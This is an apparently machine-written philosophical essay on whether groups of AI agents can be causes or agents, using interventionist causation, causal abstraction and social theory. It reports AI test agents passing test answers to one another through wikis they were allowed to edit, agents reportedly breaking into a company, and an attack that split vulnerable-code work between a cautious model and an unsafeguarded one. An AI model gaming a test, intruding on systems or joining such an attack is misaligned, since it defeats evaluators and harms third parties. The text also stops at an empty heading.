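# Whether collective AI systems can be causal agents without reifying them

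## The question and its terms

People often describe groups in the language they use for persons. A newspaper reports that the market punished a company, and a historian writes that a nation wanted war. Philosophers have long disputed what such sentences commit a speaker to. The dispute has lately reached AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, because developers now run AI systems in large groups. Three sentences of the disputed kind are:

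- Competitive pressure made a laboratory shorten its testing.
- A network of AI agents settled on a word, and newcomers adopted it.
- A swarm of AI agents attacked a company.

The AI industry uses "AI agent" to mean a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps by itself. The laboratory case is invented, but the other two sentences have real counterparts. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing in May and June 2026. The agents had found that a few small German wikis accepted their edits, and they used the pages to pass one another questions and answers from the test. Newly arrived agents mostly wrote whichever coined term was already most common on the page they were viewing. The researchers also report that agents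 from the same infrastructure broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

Someone who says one of these things may be making up to three claims. The causal claim is that some quantity describing the group made a difference to what happened: with fewer rivals close to a release, the laboratory would have tested for longer. The agency claim is that the group pursued a goal, so that the swarm as a whole was after something and acted to get it. The existence claim is that the group is a thing over and above its members, one more item in the world besides the agents and whatever passes between them. (Some speakers mean none of these. "A swarm attacked" can be short for "many agents attacked", and then a count settles it.)

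The causal claim can be true while the agency claim is false. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many low-capacity computers send traffic to one server until it fails. The combined traffic brings the server down, which no single machine could do, but the only goal belongs to the person who hijacked the machines. The paper also describes an experiment in which an adversary used language models to try to produce vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the adversary split the work between a capable, cautious model and a weaker one without safeguards, the rate rose to 43%. The combination caused the increase, but the goal was still the adversary's.

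In those cases somebody outside the group at least had the goal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, produced a group-level outcome that nobody in the group was aiming at. They ran populations of 24 language-model agents. At each step the software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. The researchers did not reward agreement across the group. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its prompt never mentioned a population, so it had no way of knowing that it belonged to one. With three of the four models, the whole population had still settled on one name by round 15. Populations do not always agree this quickly, or at all. In the simulations of *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026),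 the median run was down to three or fewer conventions within roughly 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single convention by round 400.

The existence claim also doesn't follow from the causal one. The share of a town vaccinated against measles affects whether an unvaccinated child catches it, but nobody concludes that the share is another entity alongside the residents. Even if the agency claim were true, that would not settle whether the existence claim is. Hammond and colleagues observe that a single termite is a poor candidate for the goal of building a mound, while ascribing that goal to the colony may predict the colony's behaviour very well. They add that a group's objectives supervene on those of its members, meaning that the group's objectives could not differ unless the members' did. A colony could have a goal in this sense even if it were nothing more than its termites.

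To reify a collective is to treat an abstraction or a pattern of relations as a thing that exists and acts in its own right. Ordinary scientific shorthand makes this easy to do. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports measurements of a "majority force" in groups of AI agents. This force is a number summarizing how the agents respond to majorities, but a reader could take it for something that pushes them. The paper cautions in a footnote that its human-sounding vocabulary is an aid to explanation and that the AI has no mind of its own.

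### Causes and interventions

Testing the causal claim requires a definition of "cause". In an influential one from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets X from outside and leaves the other causal relations as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says that, on this family of views, causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

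A structural causal model puts such claims in writing. It lists the variables, gives each an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything left out, and states how probable the values of the noise terms are. Take two variables, with invented numbers. Let X be 1 if most of the laboratory's rivals are within a month of a release and 0 if they are not, and suppose that the two are equally likely. Let Y be the number of weeks the laboratory spends on testing, with

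Y = −4X + U

where U stands for staffing, budget and everything else, and is 12 or 8 with equal probability whatever X is. To intervene on X is to strike out whatever normally determines it and write in a value, which Pearl denotes do(X = 1) or do(X = 0). Under do(X = 0) the laboratory tests for 12 or 8 weeks, 10 on average. Under do(X = 1) it tests for 8 or 4, which averages 6. The causal effect of the pressure is the difference: four weeks less testing.

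Suppose an outsider learns only that the laboratory tested for four weeks. Only X = 1 with U = 8 gives four weeks, so the outsider can be certain that the rivals were close. Suppose instead that a regulator orders a four-week test. The order replaces the equation for Y but does not change how close the rivals are, so the probability that they are close is still one half. Thus P(X = 1 | Y = 4) = 1, while P(X = 1 | do(Y = 4)) = 1/2. In this model, short testing is evidence of pressure but does not cause it.

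Two things can also be correlated when neither causes the other. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Critics of the laboratory have the same problem. If a new tool halves the time tests take, every laboratory tests for less time and releases sooner, so crowded release dates will accompany short testing even if nobody felt hurried.

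To rule out such mix-ups, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set conditions on what counts as an intervention. Suppose a fire at a data centre delays the rivals, and the laboratory then tests for longer. The fire counts as an intervention on the pressure only if it alone determines whether the rivals are close. It must affect the laboratory's testing only through that pressure, and not, for example, by frightening the staff into inspecting their own machines. Whatever caused the fire, such as a heatwave, must not also affect the testing by a separate route. Other causes of testing time, such as the budget, must stay the same.

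Observation cannot always replace this, however much data there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an algebraic example, which fits the laboratory if X is pressure, Y is testing time and Z is the number of faults in the product it releases. Suppose that Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, so that pressure and testing time both affect faults. Substituting for Y gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Both versions imply the same correlations among pressure, testing time and faults, but as causal models they imply different effects of intervention. If a regulator orders an extra week of testing, the number of faults changes by c under the original equation for Z and does not change under the rewritten one.

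Some philosophers object that the account is circular because intervening on X already means causing a change in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. The account can still be informative, because a researcher can know that the fire delayed the rivals without knowing whether pressure shortens testing. The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone can perform, since the moon's gravity causes tides although nobody can move the moon. On one version of the account, however, the intervention must have a coherent description, which loose talk about groups often doesn't provide. Someone who blames a laboratory's "culture" for silencing dissent has not made a testable claim until they say what would count as changing the culture while keeping everything else the same.

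### Groups, members and realisations

Agents on the wiki coined two terms for the fourth round of a test, "R4" and "#4". If ten agents each write one of these terms, the term an agent writes is a member-level variable. The share of the ten who write R4 is a group-level variable, because it describes the population as a whole. An arrangement of members that produces a given share is a realisation of that share. There are 1,024 possible arrangements and only 11 possible shares. A share of 0.7 has 120 realisations, one for each way of choosing seven agents out of ten, while a share of 1 has one.

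If agent 3 switches from #4 to R4, the share rises by a tenth at once, as a matter of arithmetic. What the members write therefore doesn't cause the share in the way that pressure causes short testing. If agent 3 is one of the seven, it would also be confused to say that the seven-in-ten share caused it to write R4. The causal question is clearer for an agent outside the count, such as an eleventh that arrives later and reads what the ten have written.

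De Marzo and colleagues put the question in this form. They compared each agent's first use of a term with the share of that term among the uses already on the page. For coined terms the probability of adoption rose almost one for one with the share, with a slope of 0.94. Their model of a newcomer choosing between forms A and B is

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

where ρ is the share of A on the page, μ_A is the chance that the newcomer writes A even when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the same for B. For coined terms the two floors add up to about 0.09 on average. If they are equal, a page on which seven uses in ten are R4 gives a newcomer a 68% chance of writing R4.

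This equation uses only the share, so the model treats all 120 realisations as one case. That could be wrong, for instance if newcomers gave more weight to the latest entry than to the rest. Such a simplification is legitimate if the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that matching interventions on the two models give matching results.

The wiki record is also observational, and nobody logged what the agents read. Runs of the same task arrived at about the same time, and they may have had some common reason both to land on a certain page and to prefer a certain form. In that case the share would predict which form they chose without influencing the choice. Ashery and colleagues were able to intervene by taking populations in which every agent had long seen only one name and adding a minority that always used another. Once the minority passed a threshold size,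 the whole population adopted its name; below the threshold, the population stayed mixed. The researchers changed the share by changing who was in the population, and a share can be changed only through the population's members.

A visible group-level outcome may not reveal what produced it. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent decides how many of its ten points to put into a common pot, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. High average contributions could come from imitation, shared expectations, or a calculation that generosity will earn favourable treatment, and the average would look the same in each case. So the researchers privately asked every agent in each round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, and showed it the answers when it next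 had to decide. This raised contributions in all four model families, by 0.58 to 1.39 points.

### Why the question arises for AI

Because software is easy to copy, a developer can train a model once and run it as many agents. Hammond and colleagues ask whether such a group could acquire goals that none of its members has. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each instructed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, that together push users' political views in one direction. That outcome would support a causal claim about the bots as a group, but Hammond and colleagues would ascribe a goal to the group only if doing so helped to predict its behaviour.

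*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes the same approach and gives it a mathematical form. It treats a sentence like "company C is pursuing a new strategy" as usually an approximation, which may be useful. It defines a collective agent as a group whose joint behaviour an observer can correctly predict by modelling it as one agent with one goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it observes.

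In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. A possible later example is the wiki episode of 2026, in which thousands of agents helped one another without instructions to do so. Three simple copying models, each with one free parameter, reproduce much of what De Marzo and colleagues measured there: how many agents gathered on a page, what they called themselves and how they worded their notes. None of the models contains a goal for the group, so these patterns are poor evidence that the agents shared one, though they may have.

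Anyone who has to stop such a group needs to know which claim is true. If newcomers only copy what is on the page, an operator can change the convention by editing the page. But a collective agent that learned of the edit would probably change its policy and keep pursuing its goal by other means.

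## What it means to reify a collective

An operator who mistakes newcomers' copying for an opponent's scheme has reified a pattern by inventing a planner behind an outcome that nobody planned. Writers also use "reification" for treating an average as a concrete thing, mistaking a human arrangement for a fact of nature, and counting a group as one more cause beside its members. A check that catches one of these mistakes can miss the others.

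### Taking an abstraction for a concrete thing

Alfred North Whitehead gave this mistake its best-known name, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). His main example was seventeenth-century physics, which described the world as a succession of arrangements of matter. Each bit of matter had a place and time that a physicist could state without mentioning any other place or time. This description worked superbly for physics, but philosophers then took it for the most concrete account of nature available. They had to conclude that roses have no scent and nightingales no song, since moving matter has neither and the mind must supply both. Whitehead thought this "quite unbelievable", and he blamed the assumption that the abstractions of physics were concrete facts, not the physics itself.

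He wanted to keep abstraction because, he wrote, nobody can think without it. But he asked that an abstraction not leave out everything that matters in experience. Newton's first law, for example, concerns an isolated body. No body is independent of the rest of the universe, but it only has to be independent in the respects that the law deals with.

Suppose a laboratory asks its staff to rate from 1 to 5 how freely they report faults, and the average is 3. A manager who concludes that the typical engineer is moderately willing to speak up has treated the average as if it described a person. Half the staff may have answered 5 and the other half 1. One can detect this error by listing what the average leaves out and checking whether the conclusion depends on any of it. The claim "The average rose after the laboratory replaced two managers" passes this test. The claim "This engineer kept quiet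 because our culture is a three" fails, because the average doesn't show how this engineer differs from the others.

### Taking a human product for a fact of nature

Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that people treat a good's value as a property of the good itself, like its weight, when it depends on relations among the people who make and exchange such goods. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács extended the point in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He thought that under capitalism, people come to see factories, law and bureaucracy as systems with their own laws, which people can calculate but not change. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann applied the idea beyond capitalism in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). They used "reification" for any case in which people experience what they have made as something other than a human product, such as a law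 of nature or the will of a god. People can reify even their own jobs, as when officials say they have no choice because of their position.

An institution can be hard to change without anyone having reified it. No driver can safely switch sides of the road alone, yet drivers know that people chose the side, and in September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right in one morning. So the better test is whether an arrangement would survive if everybody concerned acted differently, not whether any one person could change it. Sweden's rule of driving on the left did not survive such a change, whereas the tides would.

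The test divides the claim that "laboratories have to race" into two parts. Not every laboratory can be first to release a product, whatever anyone does. But how much a laboratory gains by being first depends on customers, investors and governments, who could all act differently.

### Positing an agent to explain an unplanned outcome

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society. This is the view that to explain a social phenomenon is to discover "the men or groups who are interested in the occurrence of this phenomenon" and who conspired to produce it (quoted in Pigden, *Popper Revisited or What is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, 1995). Popper regarded the view as a leftover from religion, with powerful men replacing Homer's scheming gods. He made a related complaint about Hegel and Marx, who he said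 had put an abstraction in the place of a god, "the goddess History", with powers, designs and plans (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2018). To illustrate an unplanned outcome, he described a man who urgently wants a house and, by entering the market as a buyer, helps to push prices up, which he does not want.

Pigden replies that nobody holds the view Popper attacked. That view seems to require that conspirators are behind every social phenomenon, that their plotting is enough to produce it whatever their resources, and that what happens is what they planned. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must believe that plots can fail. Pigden is right about the view as Popper words it. But people commonly make a smaller mistake of the same kind when they learn that somebody gains from an outcome and infer that somebody arranged it.

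Pigden lists good reasons for rejecting a particular conspiracy theory: the supposed plotters may not have known each other, may have been too stupid to think of the plan, or may have lacked the means. These reasons suggest a test. Whoever posits an agent should be able to say who or what it is, and to show from evidence other than the outcome that it had the aim and the means. Pigden's historical case shows why the outcome alone isn't enough. When George II came to the British throne, he hesitated in public over who would be prime minister, and rival factions in parliament bid for his favour by raising his allowance. The allowance would have gone up whether he was dithering or carrying out a plan. To decide between the two, Pigden uses the memoirs of a courtier, Lord Hervey, as evidence of what particular people at court knew. Everyone expected the post to go to Sir Spencer Compton, while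 the queen, whose influence few yet recognised, was backing Sir Robert Walpole.

Anyone who claimed that a chooser had picked the name Ashery's populations settled on would fail this test, because each agent was only trying to match its latest partner.

### Counting the group beside its members

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who is shown Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor mistakes the University for something additional to the places already shown. The same mistake about causes leads to double counting. Suppose ten people push a lorry out of the mud, each with a force of 200 newtons. Together they exert 2,000 newtons. Anyone who adds the team's push to the ten members' pushes gets 4,000 newtons, because they have counted every push twice.

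It still matters that they were a team. If the ten had pushed one after another, the force would never have exceeded 200 newtons and the lorry wouldn't have moved. It moved because they pushed at the same moment, which is a fact about how the members' actions were related. The test for whether a group is an additional cause is to hold fixed everything its members do, including when they do it and in response to whom, and then ask what the group adds. If it adds nothing, it isn't an additional cause. It may still be a cause if "the group" is a shorter description of the members' related actions, although philosophers who accept the exclusion argument deny even this when the members' actions are sufficient for the effect.

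### What methodological individualists claim

One way to avoid all these mistakes would be to explain everything social through individuals. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "methodological individualism" for this policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Individualism, Methodological*, but others had practised it before him. Its supporters have held at least four claims, and not always the same ones:

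1. The social world consists of individuals, their relations and their material surroundings.
2. An explanation of a social phenomenon must show how it results from the actions of individuals.
3. An explanation of those actions must refer to what the individuals believe and want.
4. Only individuals cause anything in social life.

The first claim is about what exists, the next two are about explanation, and the last is about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* attributes the two claims about explanation to *Economy and Society* (1922) by the sociologist Max Weber. Weber wanted to understand what people mean by their actions, and he thought only individuals mean anything by what they do. He still allowed collective nouns, and pointed out that people act on their ideas of the state or the nation, so these ideas have a large effect even if the state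 is no more than its people.

J.W.N. Watkins, a philosopher close to Popper, went further in the 1950s and held that individuals are the ultimate constituents of the social world. He allowed that an economist might explain inflation by full employment, but called this a half-way explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation would deduce the inflation from statements about people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations. According to the philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism today* (2012), Watkins also hoped to replace all social terms with compound statements about individuals. Watkins claimed that the people concerned could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information.

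Hardly anyone disputes the claim about what exists, but the other claims don't follow from it. Little's *Methodological individualism* (Understanding Society, 2008) separates reductionism, the view that theories about social things must reduce to theories about individuals, from the weaker view that social facts supervene on facts about individuals. A person can accept supervenience and still think the reduction is hopeless. Maurice Mandelbaum, a philosopher who opposed Watkins, asked how one would explain a bank withdrawal to someone who had never heard of banking. A customer hands a marked slip of paper to a stranger and receives money. To explain why the stranger pays, one has to say that she is a teller, and explaining what a teller is requires mentioning the bank.

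This is a serious problem for attempts to eliminate social terms, but perhaps not for individualism in general. In *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, Bulle and Di Iorio find it hard to justify reading individualism as a ban on social vocabulary. They think such readings bring in ideas from logical positivism that were foreign to Weber and the economist Carl Menger. On their view, an individualist can mention the bank freely, as long as the explanation is in terms of people's actions.

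The claim about causes has less support. Suppose, as the economist Ludwig von Mises held, that individuals perform all actions. In the laboratory example, the director alone orders the shorter tests. It can also be true that she would have ordered longer ones if fewer rivals had been close to a release. That second statement describes the effect of intervening on a group-level variable, and it is consistent with the first. It is also consistent with Watkins's remark about altering social tendencies, because he was speaking of what the people concerned could do jointly. All the laboratories together could slow down even if slowing down alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage.

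The requirement to cite beliefs and wants is harder to apply to populations of AI agents, since philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. An explanation can still start from the members without citing either. For example, in the copying models of the wiki agents, patterns across many pages follow from a rule about what each newcomer does.

### Durkheim's social facts

Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, usually appears as Weber's opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes his rule that sociologists should look for the cause of a social fact "among the social facts preceding it" rather than in the states of individual minds.

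In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), Durkheim defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that come to individuals from outside and constrain them. Nobody orders a Frenchman to speak French to his compatriots or to pay them in francs, but he could hardly manage otherwise. An industrialist is free to use the methods of a past century, but would certainly go bankrupt. Like the industrialist, the laboratory director is under pressure from what everyone else is doing, though no one has told her to do anything.

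Durkheim's best-known instruction, to treat social facts as things, was advice about method, though it sounds like an invitation to reify. A sociologist can't find out what crime or the family is by examining his own idea of it, any more than a chemist can find out about sulphur that way, so he has to collect evidence from outside. When critics accused Durkheim of turning society into a substance, he answered in the preface to the second edition that he had never called social facts material things. He also didn't think a society could exist without people. He compared society to bronze, which is hard although the copper and tin in it are soft.

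Durkheim's main evidence came from *Suicide* (1897). Some populations had higher suicide rates than others year after year, even though different people were dying. Protestant areas had higher rates than Catholic ones, for example, and Durkheim argued that Protestant communities bound their members together less closely. Later researchers have questioned the figures, because officials in Catholic areas may have recorded some suicides as accidents. If the figures are sound, they are some evidence that a group-level variable, how closely a community binds its members, affects the rate. But they don't support the other half of his rule, that sociologists should not look for the cause in individual minds, because weak ties can only raise the number of suicides by changing some people, for example by making them lonelier or less restrained.

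Durkheim's rule that social facts be treated as things was a rule of method, but he sometimes went further. In *Suicide* he described collective tendencies as forces as real as physical ones, acting on individuals from outside. Taken literally, this makes the group a cause in addition to its members. Berger and Luckmann read the rule more modestly and saw no contradiction between it and Weber's interest in meaning, because people make their institutions and then have to deal with them as facts.

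### Moloch

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is a widely read example of personifying a collective. Alexander takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which takes it from an ancient god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children. He asks who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it, and Ginsberg's answer is Moloch. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* lists cases from the essay, including prisoner's dilemmas, overfishing and races to the bottom. In each of these, every participant does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off.

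For example, in a game with invented profits, two laboratories each decide whether to test fully or cut their tests short. If both test fully, each earns 30. If both cut, each earns 20. If only one cuts, it earns 31 and the other earns 10. Each laboratory therefore earns more by cutting, whether its rival tests fully (31 rather than 30) or cuts (20 rather than 10). So both cut and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 30 each if both had tested fully.

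"Moloch" is a single word for the choices open to each participant, the reward for each choice, and a stable result that none of them likes. A reader who took the word literally would posit an agent to explain an unplanned outcome, and would look for someone who wanted both laboratories to earn 20. Alexander rejects that reading. He writes that nobody literally thinks a demon is responsible, and that the point of picturing the system as an agent is to show "the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

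Readers can still make other mistakes despite his disclaimer. One is to treat Moloch as a single force at work in both overfishing and a race to cut tests, which mistakes an abstraction for a concrete thing. The two problems share a general form but need different remedies, such as a catch quota for overfishing and a minimum testing period for the race. Readers who conclude that Moloch always wins make another mistake, because they treat something people produce as a fact of nature.

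Two replies to the essay focus on that last conclusion. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% would do much to rescue cooperation. Suppose each laboratory in the game values its rival's profit at a fraction w of its own. Against a careful rival, full testing is then worth 30 + 30w and cutting is worth 31 + 10w, so any w above 0.05 can keep two careful laboratories careful. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If cutting alone earned 40, w would have to be more than 0.5. And at the original profits, a laboratory that expects its rival to cut will cut too unless w is above about 0.9.

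*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues from experience that such pressures are seldom total. Competition has damaged science, but scientists have also cooperated to expose poor statistical methods and raise standards. Examples like this refute the claim that competition always destroys everything else people value, but they don't show how strong competition is in a particular industry.

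### Who could have acted otherwise

Another, practical objection to blaming a system is that it excuses the people in it. One reader of Alexander credited the essay with showing that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". That doesn't follow even in the game, where each laboratory could have tested fully and accepted a lower profit. Belshaw argues bluntly in *Flimsy value systems and loser incentive systems* that it isn't enough to say that people who do bad things are "responding to incentives", because they should also examine their values and do the right thing.

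Pigden worries that contempt for conspiracy theories can protect real conspirators in the same way. He cites the *Spycatcher* trial, in which the British government tried to stop a former intelligence officer's book from appearing in Australia. The opposing lawyer, Malcolm Turnbull, suggested to the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, that officials had earlier agreed to let a friendly writer publish secrets about the security service. Armstrong called this a very ingenious conspiracy theory and said it was untrue. Based on later evidence, Pigden thinks there probably was such an agreement.

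The reply to the objection is that blaming only individuals hides causes that no individual controls. If the board dismisses the director who cut the tests, her successor will face the same rivals and the same profit incentive. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) makes this case for AI companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, arguing that correcting or shutting down one company or system may not be enough when competition would lead others to take the same steps. He regards explanations based on the agents' behaviour and on competitive pressure as complementary, because the first suggests giving the agents better preferences and the second suggests reducing the pressure.

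The objection and the reply are compatible, since the director had a choice and the pressure made one option more expensive. But the objection does show that "competition did it" is an incomplete explanation. A useful account also covers who could have done what, and what they would have lost by doing it. The director could have kept the full tests and lost profit, and a regulator could have required them of both laboratories, so that neither was put at a disadvantage.

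A speaker can use a collective noun without reifying the collective. "The board approved the release" reports that enough directors voted for it under the board's rules, which can be checked in the minutes. Some philosophers would add that the board is itself an agent, but the sentence can be true even if they are wrong. Likewise, "The market punished the company" may mean only that many shareholders sold and the price fell. The speaker reifies the market by going on to infer something that the sales give no reason to believe, such as that the market holds a grudge against the company.

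## When a group-level variable counts as a cause

An operator who wants seven of the ten entries on a wiki page to read R4 has to choose which seven. If newcomers respond the same way whichever seven the operator chooses, a 0.7 share of R4 entries has a single effect. Otherwise, the effect depends on which entries read R4.

### Ambiguous manipulation

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), observe that accounts of intervention differ in detail but all assume that it makes no difference how one sets a variable. Their counterexample is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds. In their invented case, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it:

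| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is then 10% if the treatment raised HDL and lowered LDL, and 80% if it did the reverse. In the example's population, where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, about 48% have heart disease. So the same change in total cholesterol could cut the patient's risk to about a fifth of the population's rate or raise it to about two-thirds above that rate. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because total cholesterol doesn't determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which are what affect the heart.

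We can't learn much about how total cholesterol affects heart disease just by observing people. About 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease, because high LDL is the more common way to reach that level. But no single combination of LDL and HDL levels produces a risk of 61%.

If someone asks for the effect of setting the total to medium, Spirtes and Scheines would accept as an answer the whole range, an estimate weighted by how probable each combination is, or "can't tell". They regard it as misleading to give 10% alone or 80% alone, yet a randomised trial produces this kind of answer. A trial of one drug might find a risk of 10%, and its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to a risk of 80%.

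Trials on groups have the same weakness. In the laboratory where half the staff rated their willingness to report faults at 5 and the other half at 1, one programme could raise the average from 3 to 4 by moving every 1 to a 3. Another could do so by moving half of the 1s to 5 and leaving the rest unchanged. If only one engineer can see a serious fault, the two programmes may differ a good deal in how often anyone reports it.

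The ambiguity disappears if both ways of reaching a medium total give the same risk. In a second version of the example, low, medium and high totals give heart disease risks of 10%, 30% and 80%, whatever the mix. Spirtes and Scheines then call the total's effect on heart disease determinate. Its effect on another disease is still ambiguous, because that disease depends on HDL alone, affecting 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL. Whether a group-level variable counts as a cause therefore depends on the effect in question.

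Data can sometimes show which case holds even if nobody has measured the components. In the example, the other disease is a sign of high HDL. If people with a medium total get heart disease equally often whether or not they have the other disease, the mix probably makes no difference to the heart. Spirtes and Scheines show that, under their assumptions, a researcher can then read the effect of setting the total directly from the observed risks. To get this result, they had to relax a common assumption called faithfulness, which is roughly that independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from numbers that happen to balance. Here the numbers must balance, because both mixtures have to give exactly 30%. This balance is less of a coincidence if whatever is affected responds to the total itself, as a seller who could see only the average price in a market would respond to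 that average.

### Three sellers

Suppose two AI agents set prices for the same product, and a third agent sets its own price after seeing theirs.

If the third seller copies the average price of the first two, then setting that average to 10 makes the third charge 10, whether the first two charge 10 and 10 or 8 and 12. The effect is determinate, and the average price affects what the third seller charges.

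If the third seller copies the lower of the other two prices, setting their average to 10 has no definite effect. The third seller charges 10 when the prices are 10 and 10, but 8 when they are 8 and 12. The right variable is then the minimum rather than the average, because setting the lower price to 8 makes the third seller charge 8 whether the other price is 9 or 50.

An analyst could easily miss this in ordinary market records. When the first two sellers charge nearly the same, their average and minimum rise and fall together, and either predicts the third price well. The difference appears when somebody changes only one of the two prices. Say both sellers charge 10, and a regulator who wants higher prices persuades one of them to charge 14. The average rises to 12, but the third seller still charges 10.

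The average may still be good enough. The lower of two prices equals their average minus half the gap between them:

min(p₁, p₂) = m − g/2

where m is the average and g is the gap. If the gap never exceeds 2, somebody who predicts that the third seller will charge the average is wrong by at most 1. Predicting m − ½ is better still, since this is never off by more than ½. Both guarantees depend on the gap staying small, though, so they fail for any policy that pushes the two prices apart.

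### Causal abstraction

The comparison of 10 and 10 with 8 and 12 is an informal version of a mathematical test. The test starts from a detailed structural causal model of the members, with variables X, and a simpler one of the group, with variables Y. Two maps connect the two models.

- The map τ turns each state of the members into a state of the group. For the sellers, τ(p₁, p₂, q) = (m, q), where q is the third seller's price.
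- The map ω turns each intervention on the members into an intervention on the group. For the sellers, it turns "set p₁ to 8 and p₂ to 12" into "set m to 10".

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the simpler model an exact transformation of the detailed one if

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

for every member-level intervention i that the modeller wants to cover. On the left, one intervenes on the members, waits for the result and then summarises it. On the right, one summarises the intervention first and works out the result in the simpler model. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes the requirement as one that interventions and transformations commute. The definition also requires every group-level intervention in the model to correspond to at least one member-level intervention. And ω has to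 preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another among the members, its counterpart does so for the group.

Suppose the third seller copies the average of the first two prices, which are set to 8 and 12. The member-level result is (8, 12, 10), which τ translates into an average, m, of 10 and a third price, q, of 10. The simpler model, in which q = m, gives the same result when m is set to 10. If the third seller instead copies the lower price, the result is (8, 12, 8), so m is 10 and q is 8. But if the first two prices are both set to 10, m and q are both 10. Both interventions translate into "set m to 10", and no equation can give q two different values for the same m. A model that uses the minimum of the first two prices instead of their average avoids this problem.

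In Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, the modeller supplies ω separately from τ. Someone who wanted to keep the average as a cause could therefore translate "set the prices to 8 and 12" as "set the average to 10 and the third seller's price to 8". The two sides of the equation would then agree, but only because the translation itself sets the third price. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) derives ω from τ instead. On its definition, a member-level intervention corresponds to a group-level one only if the states it allows, once summarised by τ, are exactly the states the group-level one allows. An intervention on the first two prices leaves the third open, so its translation must too. An intervention that fixes only the first price at 8 has no translation, because the average could still be anything from 4 upwards.

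Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if it covers every possible intervention in the simpler model. A strong abstraction is constructive if each group-level variable summarises its own block of member-level variables and the blocks don't overlap. For the sellers, one block holds the first two prices and the other holds the third. A "price climate" defined as the average of all three prices would break this rule, because it would include the third seller's price and so be bound to move with it. Beckers and Halpern think constructive abstraction is the cleanest of their definitions, though they keep the weaker ones for some uses. They also conjectured that, given a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers counterexamples.

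An abstraction can be exact but useless. A map that sends every state of the market to the single value "open" passes the test, because the resulting model makes no prediction that could fail. A list of everybody's prices also passes, but it simplifies nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and perhaps there can't be a general one, since the choice depends on what somebody wants to know. Someone who cares only about the third seller's price can drop everything except the minimum, but someone who also wants to know what the first two sellers earn has to keep more detail.

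The copying equation for the wiki agents is an exact abstraction only if the order of the entries makes no difference. One could test this by building pages with the same seven-to-three split, putting the R4 entries first on some and last on others, and comparing what newcomers write. There is more reason to trust the minority's share as a variable in the experiments where a committed minority overturned the name a population used, because the software paired agents at random and it should hardly matter which agents belonged to the minority. If agents could meet only fixed neighbours, a clustered minority might have a different effect from a scattered one of the same size.

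### Approximate abstraction

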